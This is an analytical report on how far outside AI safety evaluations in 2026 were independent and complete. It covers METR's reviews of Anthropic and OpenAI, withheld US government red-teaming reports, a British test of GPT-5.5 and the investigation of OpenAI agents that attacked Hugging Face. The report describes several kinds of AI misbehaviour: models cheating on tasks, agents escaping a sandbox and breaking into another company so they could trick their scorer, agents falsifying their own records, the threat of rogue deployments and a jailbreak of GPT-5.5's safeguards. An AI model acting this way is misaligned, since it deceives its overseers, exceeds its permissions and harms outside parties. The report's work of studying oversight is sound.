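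METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes further problems with the survey. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if every employee had chosen it, they could all have thought the chance was 40%, which is not very low. Employees read in the survey's introduction that the company would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, though METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them.

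The sample was small as well. Even if all 16 had answered "no", and Anthropic had picked them at random, up to about 17% of its staff could still have disagreed, since

(1 − 0.17)^16 ≈ 0.05

or a one-in-20 chance of drawing 16 people who all say "no". METR regarded this as a minor problem compared with the wording of the answers. It also doubted that people can judge such things well. In an experiment of its own in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed that the tools had made them faster.

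The argument also had a gap. Even if Opus 4.6 couldn't fully replace researchers, it might greatly speed up AI progress by doing all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. A survey about full replacement would not rule this out.

METR (2026) therefore called the report's evidence "inadequate" to establish its conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 was too weak and because there were no public reports of the model automating an important field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the original report.

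A reviewer can agree with a conclusion but reject the argument for it, and a press release can easily blur the difference. The statement "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would be true but would leave out METR's most useful finding.

### What a critical review shows about independence

METR disclosed that Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews, as well as a right to redact sensitive information. Anthropic didn't use the veto. In March, its publication review led METR to reword one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. In May, it led to no changes.

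The veto was also weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. If no review had appeared, readers would have had reason to suspect a bad result.

The May review is good evidence that METR was willing to criticise a company on which it depends for access. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to go through the survey question by question. The review is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would tolerate, because in all three reviews METR agreed with the company's overall conclusion and found no issue that it classed as "critical", its most serious grade. Opus 4.6 had also been on sale for months by May. Nobody outside the two organisations knows what would happen if METR concluded that an unreleased model was dangerous and Anthropic disagreed.

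When METR published the first review, it warned that it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the process. Several of the checklist's statements concern what is "known" or what the developer has "observed", so a company that avoided looking for a problem could truthfully confirm that it knew of none. It could also answer follow-up questions narrowly, or supply a calculation that METR cannot repeat.

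Anthropic would have run some risk of exposure if it had lied outright to METR. METR asked it to make the checklist available to its employees, so anyone who knew an answer was false would have had a chance to notice. METR also asked whether any employee had raised a formal complaint about the risk report, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports that it was breaking its safety policy on sabotage risks. These safeguards depend on employees speaking up and on the company passing on what they say.

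### GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

In June 2026 METR published a summary of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon therefore depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
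|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

An upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR (2026) considered none of these numbers a robust measurement, and it deserves credit for publishing all three. It could have reported only the 11.3-hour figure and correctly said that it had followed its standard method.

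METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. Since its own measurement had failed, it relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. Because some of the evidence came from the developer, METR's status as an outsider is a weaker reason to trust this conclusion.

OpenAI also shared information about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents, since this suggested that the company would also catch something worse. But METR warned that if future models seemed much better behaved, they might only have become better at avoiding detection. It thought that a traditional test before release could never determine whether this had happened, because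 evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

The terms were much like those for GPT-5. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But it said that OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight that the public could rely on.

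The developer had even more direct influence over the wording for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR (2026) drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could "review and edit the text", and METR signed off on the result. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

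METR said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its safety policies. Anthropic reports in the summary at the front of its *System Card* (2026) that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and adds that external testing was "consistent with this determination". Both statements can be true, because a short test can be consistent with a claim without being able to confirm it. Someone who reads only the front of a system card may miss the difference.

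| METR publication | Developer's power over the text | What METR reported about its use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Review and approval | Three kinds of material removed |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 review, October 2025 | Review before publication | No changes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Redaction and general veto | One minor issue reworded |
| Automated research review, May 2026 | Redaction and general veto | No redactions |
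| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review and approval, with a legal right to block some conclusions | No changes to conclusions or tone |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Review and editing | METR signed off on the final text |

Over these 13 months METR became more open about the developers' powers, but the developers gave up little of that power in evaluations of new models and more in other work. Companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve it. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic agreed to have a team of METR staff work inside the company under terms that gave Anthropic no veto.

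## Government evaluations that were withheld or left incomplete

Government officials who arrange an evaluation can also decide not to publish the report, so they don't need a contract to keep it private. Unlike developers, they have no model to sell, but they can still have reasons to hide a bad result because they answer to politicians, rely on developers for access to unreleased models, and sometimes have their own work under test.

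### The unpublished NIST exercise

In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, held a two-day red-teaming exercise in Arlington, Virginia, in which participants attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises an investigation by WIRED magazine, which found that participants discovered 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The organisers finished a report, but NIST never published it.

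Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe the design of the exercise. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that ran it with the government. Any adult living in the US could enter an online qualifying round, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three language models break rules in harmless settings, for example by giving away the plot of a television series. The organisers then chose the Arlington teams from the 30 highest scorers.

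Four companies had applied to have their products attacked. According to The Decoder, the products were Meta's language model Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars, and a security system from Robust Intelligence. Two teams tried to make them misbehave in six categories of risk taken from AI 600-1, NIST's own framework for managing the risks of generative AI. The teams also assessed whether the framework was useful for this kind of testing.

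The press reported some of the findings. Llama's safeguards failed when testers wrote in certain non-English languages, and other products disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The testers also found some of the framework's categories too vague to use in practice. Because the report criticised NIST's work as well as the companies', NIST had a stake in it.

WIRED's sources said that NIST held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. One participant suspected that opposition to work on diversity was the reason, and another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, declined to comment. These accounts are anonymous and partly guesswork,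 so the motive remains uncertain. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 called for this kind of red teaming, so the administration probably did not object to the method. But the plan also ordered NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its framework, so a report organised around the old categories would have been awkward.

NIST did publish the results of the wider pilot programme linked to the online round. NIST (2025) includes the test prompts, the instructions to the attackers and the scores. It could publish these safely because the tasks used television spoilers in place of private or dangerous information, and because it identified the three applications only by letter. Much less has been published about Arlington. Kennedy and colleagues give no findings from it and attribute it to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner", although they name NIST as their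 partner in the online round.

Readers can learn little from the number 139 alone, because they don't know how many attempts failed, how the successes were divided among the four products, how serious they were, or whether the companies fixed the flaws. A long attack on a fairly safe product could produce the same count as a short attack on a less safe one. Representatives of the companies attended, so the companies could at least start on repairs. But anyone can download Llama and build a product on it, and the firms that had done so didn't get that warning.

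### How the US testing centre stopped publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, tests leading models in cooperation with their developers. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Officials were reportedly concerned that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

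President Trump had signed the order a week earlier. It requires three agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, according to a letter to the White House from the Republican senator Ted Budd (Budd, 2026). It lets the director of the National Security Agency, one of the three, decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Another, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Outsiders will have trouble judging whether the remaining staff can do the work well if the results are classified.

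Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish again where possible. He cited two earlier CAISI evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, from September 2025 and May 2026. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI needed no permission to test them, and other researchers could check its results.

Outsiders can't do the same for an unreleased American model, which CAISI sees only by agreement with the developer. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the details of these agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

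CAISI may have started omitting findings even before the pause. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on content manipulation. If so, a reader comparing the evaluations couldn't tell whether CAISI had stopped running those tests or had run them and withheld the results.

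The pause was still in effect in November 2026, when AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told AP that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In August, the administration also completed a voluntary framework for testing leading models, but it had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

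The centre still publishes advice on methods, but the public has no access to what the government finds when it tests models. On 24 November the centre invited public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI adds to what a person could do without it.

### The British test of GPT-5.5

In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a result that was bad for OpenAI but couldn't finish its evaluation, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI found that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.5, was the most capable in the world at individual hacking tasks. The model could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours.

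OpenAI released a version to the general public and relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. The model was supposed to refuse dangerous requests except from users OpenAI had vetted, and the company monitored requests and banned suspicious accounts. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works for many different requests.

OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, and that outside testers it had brought in confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. A "verified" jailbreak is one that somebody has already found, so this result doesn't show how many others exist. AISI was unable to run proper tests "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration", as quoted by Transformer. It neither found that the new safeguards failed nor approved them, but someone who remembers only that AISI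 tested GPT-5.5 may assume that it approved them.

An AI product consists of a model plus filters, monitoring, account rules and settings, and the developer can change any of these after a test. Such changes affect some findings more than others. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI broke them, so AISI's finding about the safeguards is out of date, but the released model could presumably still hack as well as the one AISI tested. The mismatch between tested and released versions of Llama 4 and o3 mainly inflated the models' reputations, whereas the mismatch for GPT-5.5 left untested the safeguards meant to keep the public from using a dangerous ability.

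A retest would have helped, though a short one would have proved less than people might expect. Suppose that a team takes six hours on average to break the original safeguards. The repair either closed one hole and left others that are just as easy to find, or made the safeguards ten times harder to break, so that the average rises to 60 hours. If the team is equally likely to succeed at any moment, the chance that it finds nothing in t hours, when the average is m hours, is

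P(nothing found) = e^(−t/m)

The last column of the table comes from applying Bayes' rule to a retest that finds nothing, starting from even odds between the two kinds of repair.

| Length of retest | Chance of finding nothing after a weak repair | Chance of finding nothing after a strong repair | Chance that the repair was strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retest | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 6 hours | 37% | 90% | 71% |
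| 12 hours | 14% | 82% | 86% |
| 24 hours | 2% | 67% | 97% |

Six more hours without a jailbreak would have left considerable doubt, but a full day would have removed most of it. Real attackers also have more than a day, and a safeguard that holds for 60 hours on average would not stop a determined group for long.

OpenAI chose the release date, so it could have waited for AISI to finish. By releasing a model before testing ends, a developer can limit what a government learns without editing the government's report. The hashes and enclaves described earlier could help show that the released version matches the tested one, but only until the next update, and developers often adjust safeguards after release.

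### The case for official secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that publishing the results could help attackers. Criminals could use a list of 139 working attacks until the companies had fixed the weaknesses, and some are hard to fix in a model that people have already downloaded. A detailed comparison of models' hacking skills could also help an attacker choose one. This danger justifies hiding methods and some results, but it doesn't explain why the Commerce Department would hide the existence of a testing agreement.

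Officials can also argue that developers will be more candid in private. Access is voluntary in the US, and the June order only asks companies to offer it up to 30 days before a model's wider release. A company that expects public criticism could refuse access or hand over less. The evidence for this is mixed. Three large developers signed agreements while CAISI was still publishing, and OpenAI called for the centre to be strengthened a week before the Journal's story. But the evaluations Budd cited were of a Chinese competitor, so American companies may not have expected the same treatment.

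Secrecy does more harm when the government has its own interest in the result. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as the AI industry's main point of contact in the government, and the administration wants American AI to lead the world. Critics told AP that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that moving closer to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be true, and without published results outsiders can't tell whether the added influence weakens the findings.

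Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist quoted by thezvi in *AI #172*, pointed out that the confidential results will still matter when the federal government buys AI. A supplier could lose a contract over a finding that neither its competitors nor the public can examine.

If the government publishes no reports on any model, its silence about a particular one isn't a bad sign. This is one advantage of a complete pause over selective release, but it disappears once officials make exceptions, for instance by publishing only unflattering reports on foreign models.

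### What a government could publish safely

AP compares AI testing with car safety, where a US agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. The comparison is imperfect because a description of a jailbreak, unlike crash data, helps people reproduce the failure it describes. A government can avoid this problem by separating the result from the method, much as Canada's AI safety institute recommends in the guidance mentioned earlier.

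| Subject | Could be published | Should usually stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| The test | Dates, risks covered, version tested, hours of expert work | Prompts and answer keys |
| Weaknesses | How many in each product, how serious, how many the developer has fixed | Steps for reproducing them |
| Repairs | Whether the government retested the released version | How the filters work |
| Dangerous abilities | An overall score, compared with earlier models | Attacks or procedures that succeeded |

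AISI's findings on GPT-5.5 come close to this. AISI reported that experts had broken the safeguards, how long that took, and that it had not verified the repair, without revealing the method.

The US centre's partners have published in a similar way since the pause. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a test it developed with CAISSI using 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were right about half the time, and that the best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. Scale keeps the test data private. If a company can publish these results from a government partnership, fear of chemical weapons can't justify withholding every score.

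A government that tests models with harmless stand-ins for dangerous information, as NIST's pilot did with television spoilers, can publish even the prompts. The results are weaker evidence, because a developer may have trained its model to protect weapons information but not spoilers. For the Arlington exercise, NIST could have released counts by product and the number of repairs without disclosing the 139 methods. It could also have published the criticism of its own framework in full, because knowing that a category is too vague doesn't help anyone attack a model.

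## Two 2026 investigations that described their own limits

METR published two investigations in 2026 and described the restrictions on both in unusual detail. The Frontier Risk Report, published in May, assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, reported on an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. Both times, METR told readers what the companies could remove and acknowledged that its need to stay on good terms with developers had influenced some of its choices.

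### How METR assessed four companies

METR wanted to know whether agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It considered whether they had the means, the motive and the opportunity. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and had four stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. It also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored them, and how fast its AI was progressing.
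2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but as a notice rather than a request for approval, and made minor corrections and additions after hearing their comments.

No company could veto the public report, though a company could still weaken a conclusion in the third stage by refusing to release the facts behind it. METR also assessed whatever the companies were using during the period, instead of one model about to go on sale, so no company could cut the work short by releasing a model early.

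METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not make one that would survive a determined effort to find it or shut it down. It expected a deployment that could survive such an effort to become substantially more plausible within months.

The reassuring part of this conclusion depended more on the companies' word. METR thought monitoring would probably work because the best models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a monitor could read it. It based this partly on its own tests and partly on the companies' accounts of how they had built the models and their statements that they had not trained the reasoning to look readable.

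### What the redaction summary statement covers

The Frontier Risk Report opens with a redaction summary statement, in which METR publicly states whether the companies removed information important to its conclusions. METR wrote that they had not, except where noted in the text. If a company had removed something important and METR could not describe the gap in the text, METR would have had to "qualify" the statement, much as a financial auditor qualifies an opinion on accounts it can't fully support.

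Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this judgement subjective. It acknowledged that companies had removed several interesting details supporting its main claims, and that it had not noted these removals.

The statement therefore covers METR's conclusions, which may not be what a reader cares about. Suppose a company removed the number of times its agents had tried to switch off a monitor. If METR had plenty of other evidence that agents sometimes do this, its conclusion would stand and it would not need to mention the redaction. But a customer of that company might consider the number the most important fact in the report. Readers also can't count these redactions, whereas they could in Anthropic's own risk reports because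 Anthropic marked each one.

The statement also can't cover facts that a company never gave METR, but it is still a real concession by the companies. In a separate exercise at OpenAI in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from their public summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

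### How the admitted limits could bias the report

Each company had the right to leave unannounced until it approved the release of its non-public information. A company that disliked its private report had the strongest reason to do so. If 30 of 100 companies had a serious problem and half of those 30 left, only 15 of the remaining 85, or 18%, would have the problem, so the industry would look safer than it was. Readers can't detect this, because a company that left looks the same as one that METR never approached. One company's departure would not affect the findings about the others, but each company could threaten to leave while negotiating over what METR could disclose.

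METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Companies are more likely to remove embarrassing facts than flattering ones, so the redactions METR didn't contest probably made the companies look better. They also made METR's warnings look less well supported than they were. Readers can detect a removal only if METR judged it important enough to mention.

In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. Careful writers drop weak claims anyway. These omissions would bias the report only if METR kept equally weak claims that flattered a company, and readers cannot check whether it did.

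METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which protects the weakest company and denies the strongest any credit. Readers can easily see that there is no ranking, but they can't reconstruct one. For example, METR found that monitoring systems were "of variable quality", so readers know that some are worse than others but not which.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. METR had no similar exercise at the other three companies, so this result doesn't show that Anthropic's monitoring was the worst. A reader who concluded that it was would be penalising Anthropic for letting an outsider attack its monitoring.

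Most of these pressures favour the companies, so METR's warning that small rogue deployments were plausible is more credible than its reassurance that robust ones were not plausible. METR made the warning even though the companies could remove evidence for it. Donors can create the opposite pressure, but they did not control what the companies released.

Such caveats easily get lost in summaries. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its supporters, describes the Frontier Risk Report as the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind and says METR could state its conclusion "without the caveats needed by previous projects". The update doesn't mention silent exit or redactions. METR was probably thinking of its better access, which did make some old caveats unnecessary, but a donor who read only the update would not know that there were new ones.

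### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended this, and it discovered that its agents were responsible only about a week after the attack.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the terms of the investigation and its findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood.

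| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI, though nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later |
| Questions | Seven, about the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and the effect of the test itself |
| The main model | No access |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis |
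| Publication | The investigators could describe the broad scope and terms, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done but could not rerun it with different instructions to see whether it would have behaved better or worse.

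The day before METR agreed to these terms, it published a proposal for investigating such incidents. METR wanted companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious ones in more depth, The Decoder reported. The OpenAI investigation left out three questions from that proposal that a reader needs answered to know whether the incident could happen again: whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

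OpenAI's redactions were mostly visible. The investigators' private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published report to 30. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They also noted that OpenAI had removed some context about how it trained and used the main model. OpenAI also removed part of the name that one of the leading agents had given itself.

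OpenAI's influence on the wording is harder to see. The investigators submitted six drafts between 1 and 21 August, and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They published a timeline of the drafts but not the drafts themselves, so readers can't tell whether the tone became more accurate or just gentler. METR, by contrast, had published two versions of its review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, which let readers see what had changed.

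### What the investigators learned on the last visit

OpenAI originally invited the investigators for only two days. They started with about 80 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and received about 200 more after asking for broader data. They received the full set of messages the agents had exchanged only late on the final day.

On the second visit, the investigators checked how much relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. They took 100 random messages, identified 15 about the Hugging Face attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

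OpenAI then invited them back and provided a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that sent them, and found the probable author of six more. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

The extra data corrected mistakes. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a recurring term in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the last visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one directing much of the others' work. Only then did they also discover that agents had falsified parts of their own records.

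If OpenAI had not extended the invitation, the investigators would have had to publish an account based on less than a third of the activity, which they were prepared to do with a clear warning. OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the slower and more revealing option, but the quality of the outside report depended on that choice.

Six days was also too short for three people to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk told the New York Times, in a story The Indian Express carried as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that this analysis was "very credulous". In one case, an agent did not make clear that the behaviour it was describing was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch the agents lying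 outright, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

This weakens some findings more than others. For example, the investigators found only rare, weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from humans, but they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search for those signs, and it may have missed stronger ones. The main facts about the attack are more reliable because the investigators could check them against the messages.

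### What the outside review added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. The two reports give the same outline of the incident but differ on some important points, and each covers subjects the other leaves out.

| Subject | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Why the agents attacked Hugging Face | To find solutions to their test tasks | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it |
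| Tampering with records | No attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see | About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them apparently small trials |
| Warning signs in May and June | Described | Outside the agreed scope |
| The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems | Described | Outside the agreed scope |
| Repairs | Described | Outside the agreed scope |

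The difference over motive matters most. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of making contact with each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. They then spent days looking for a way to make the answers seem legitimate, because they wrongly expected OpenAI's scorer to check how they got the answers. If the agents had only wanted to steal answers, storing them somewhere safer might have prevented the attack. But the agents were trying to deceive the system that judged them, and would have had a reason to do so wherever the answers were stored.

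The statements about tampering are hard to reconcile. Both could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read records other than the transcripts the investigators received, but neither report settles whether they did. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope. But OpenAI had seen their drafts, so it had a chance to explain the difference.

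The outside report also gave the public a better idea of the scale. It reported about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 that joined the attack, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had left out its instructions to the agents and the messages it had shown at a security conference earlier that month. Wijk and colleagues quoted many of the messages and described the main instruction, which was to use only one specified weakness in the target software.

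OpenAI's report includes the facts most embarrassing to its management. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff linked the activity to the same hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A company that wanted only to protect its image would probably have left out these admissions, so they are credible even without outside confirmation.

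OpenAI's claims about its repairs are less well supported. It wrote that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI designed the monitoring after it knew what to look for, and METR and Redwood could not test the claim in this investigation because doing so was outside the agreed scope.

### Whether OpenAI received unearned credit

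Critics argue that an investigation on these terms lets OpenAI appear open while avoiding most of the scrutiny that an independent investigation would bring. OpenAI chose the period covered and could remove anything from the text, so the report could be accurate and still omit the worst events. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, partly agreed. He told the New York Times that the investigation covered "arguably not even the most important parts", because he thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems mattered more for judging how serious the incident was.

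Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) made a similar argument in November, when OpenAI announced further outside assessments. It pointed to the six days and the reliance on AI analysis, and argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what outsiders could examine. Mother Jones' parent organisation and the New York Times have sued OpenAI over copyright, and both disclosed this. Their interest doesn't affect the facts about the terms, which come from the investigators.

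Wijk and colleagues had already addressed this concern in a footnote. They wrote that they knew a harsh process might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this had affected their drafting and redaction decisions. But they stood by their claims, praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data than it had first offered, and called the investigation a strong precedent. Platformer, a technology newsletter, also pointed out that nobody had required OpenAI to make so much public.

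OpenAI deserves credit for openness about the agents' behaviour that week. It gave outsiders more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and they used them to give an account of the motive that differed from OpenAI's. But their work is not outside support for OpenAI's repairs, its earlier decisions or the safety of its other models. OpenAI's report accurately described the work as a review of "model behavior", but a reader who knows only that independent experts investigated the incident will probably assume that they checked those things too.

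The critics and the investigators disagree mainly about what OpenAI would have done if METR and Redwood had refused. If it would have offered better terms, they settled for too little. But OpenAI was under no obligation to invite anyone, so in this incident it seems more likely that it would have published its own report alone, and the public would have lost the best evidence about the motive and the falsified records. The effect on later incidents is less clear, because a developer can now cite six days and a restricted scope as the accepted standard. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that AI companies could open up further, noting that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the companies behind them also have secrets to protect.

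### How the hope of another invitation affects a report

METR wrote in both reports that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. A reader commented below the summary of the Frontier Risk Report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

Even an evaluator that cares only about the public has a reason to soften its report. Let b be the value to readers of including a particular criticism, p the increase in the chance that the developer will refuse access next time, and V the value to the public of the next investigation. The evaluator does more good by including the criticism only if

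b > p × V

Suppose the next investigation is worth 100, and publishing a criticism makes the developer two percentage points more likely to refuse it. The evaluator should then drop the criticism if it is worth less than 2. If the developer is more easily offended and the increase is ten points, the evaluator should drop anything worth less than 10. A finding worth 50 would be published in either case. The developer therefore benefits from a reputation for being touchy, even if it never threatens anyone.

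So an evaluator with this kind of dependence is likely to drop minor criticisms and soften its tone long before it hides a major danger. That fits METR's account of dropping weak, peripheral claims. But small omissions can add up, since a reader who would have been alarmed by ten minor failings at a company sees none of them. The incentive to soften criticism also grows as access improves, because the evaluator has more to lose.

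Publicity weakens the incentive. A company that is publicly known to be under investigation by METR will look bad if it shuts METR out after a critical report, so it is less likely to do so. A right of silent exit removes that protection until the company has approved its disclosures.

### Whether candour should make readers more confident

When an evaluator admits a limit, readers should usually become less confident in the findings it affects. Learning about silent exit, for example, gives them a new reason to doubt that the Frontier Risk Report represents the whole industry. But they should not conclude that the report is worse than one that mentions no limits.

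Suppose 60 of 100 evaluations have terms that favour the sponsor, and half of the 60 reports disclose them. The other 70 reports don't mention such terms, but 30 of them (43%) are on evaluations that had them. A reader who fully trusts those 70 reports and discounts the 30 that disclosed their terms is making a mistake, and gives evaluators a reason not to disclose next time.

Candour is also some evidence of general honesty. METR had little to gain from telling readers that it had left out unflattering claims, and nobody outside METR could have discovered the omission. An evaluator that volunteers such a fact is probably more reliable when it says that the redactions did not affect its conclusions. The evidence would be stronger if METR had risked more by being candid. An organisation whose reputation depends on openness benefits from admitting flaws, and a general admission carries little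 risk.

An admission is most useful when it lets readers estimate the size of a problem. The Hugging Face report, by Wijk and colleagues, gives the number of permitted quotations, the dates of the drafts and the share of activity that the data covered, so readers can judge how much most of these limits matter. METR's Frontier Risk Report describes the kinds of things it left out but not how many there were, so readers know which way to adjust their view of the four companies but can't tell by how much.

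## METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026

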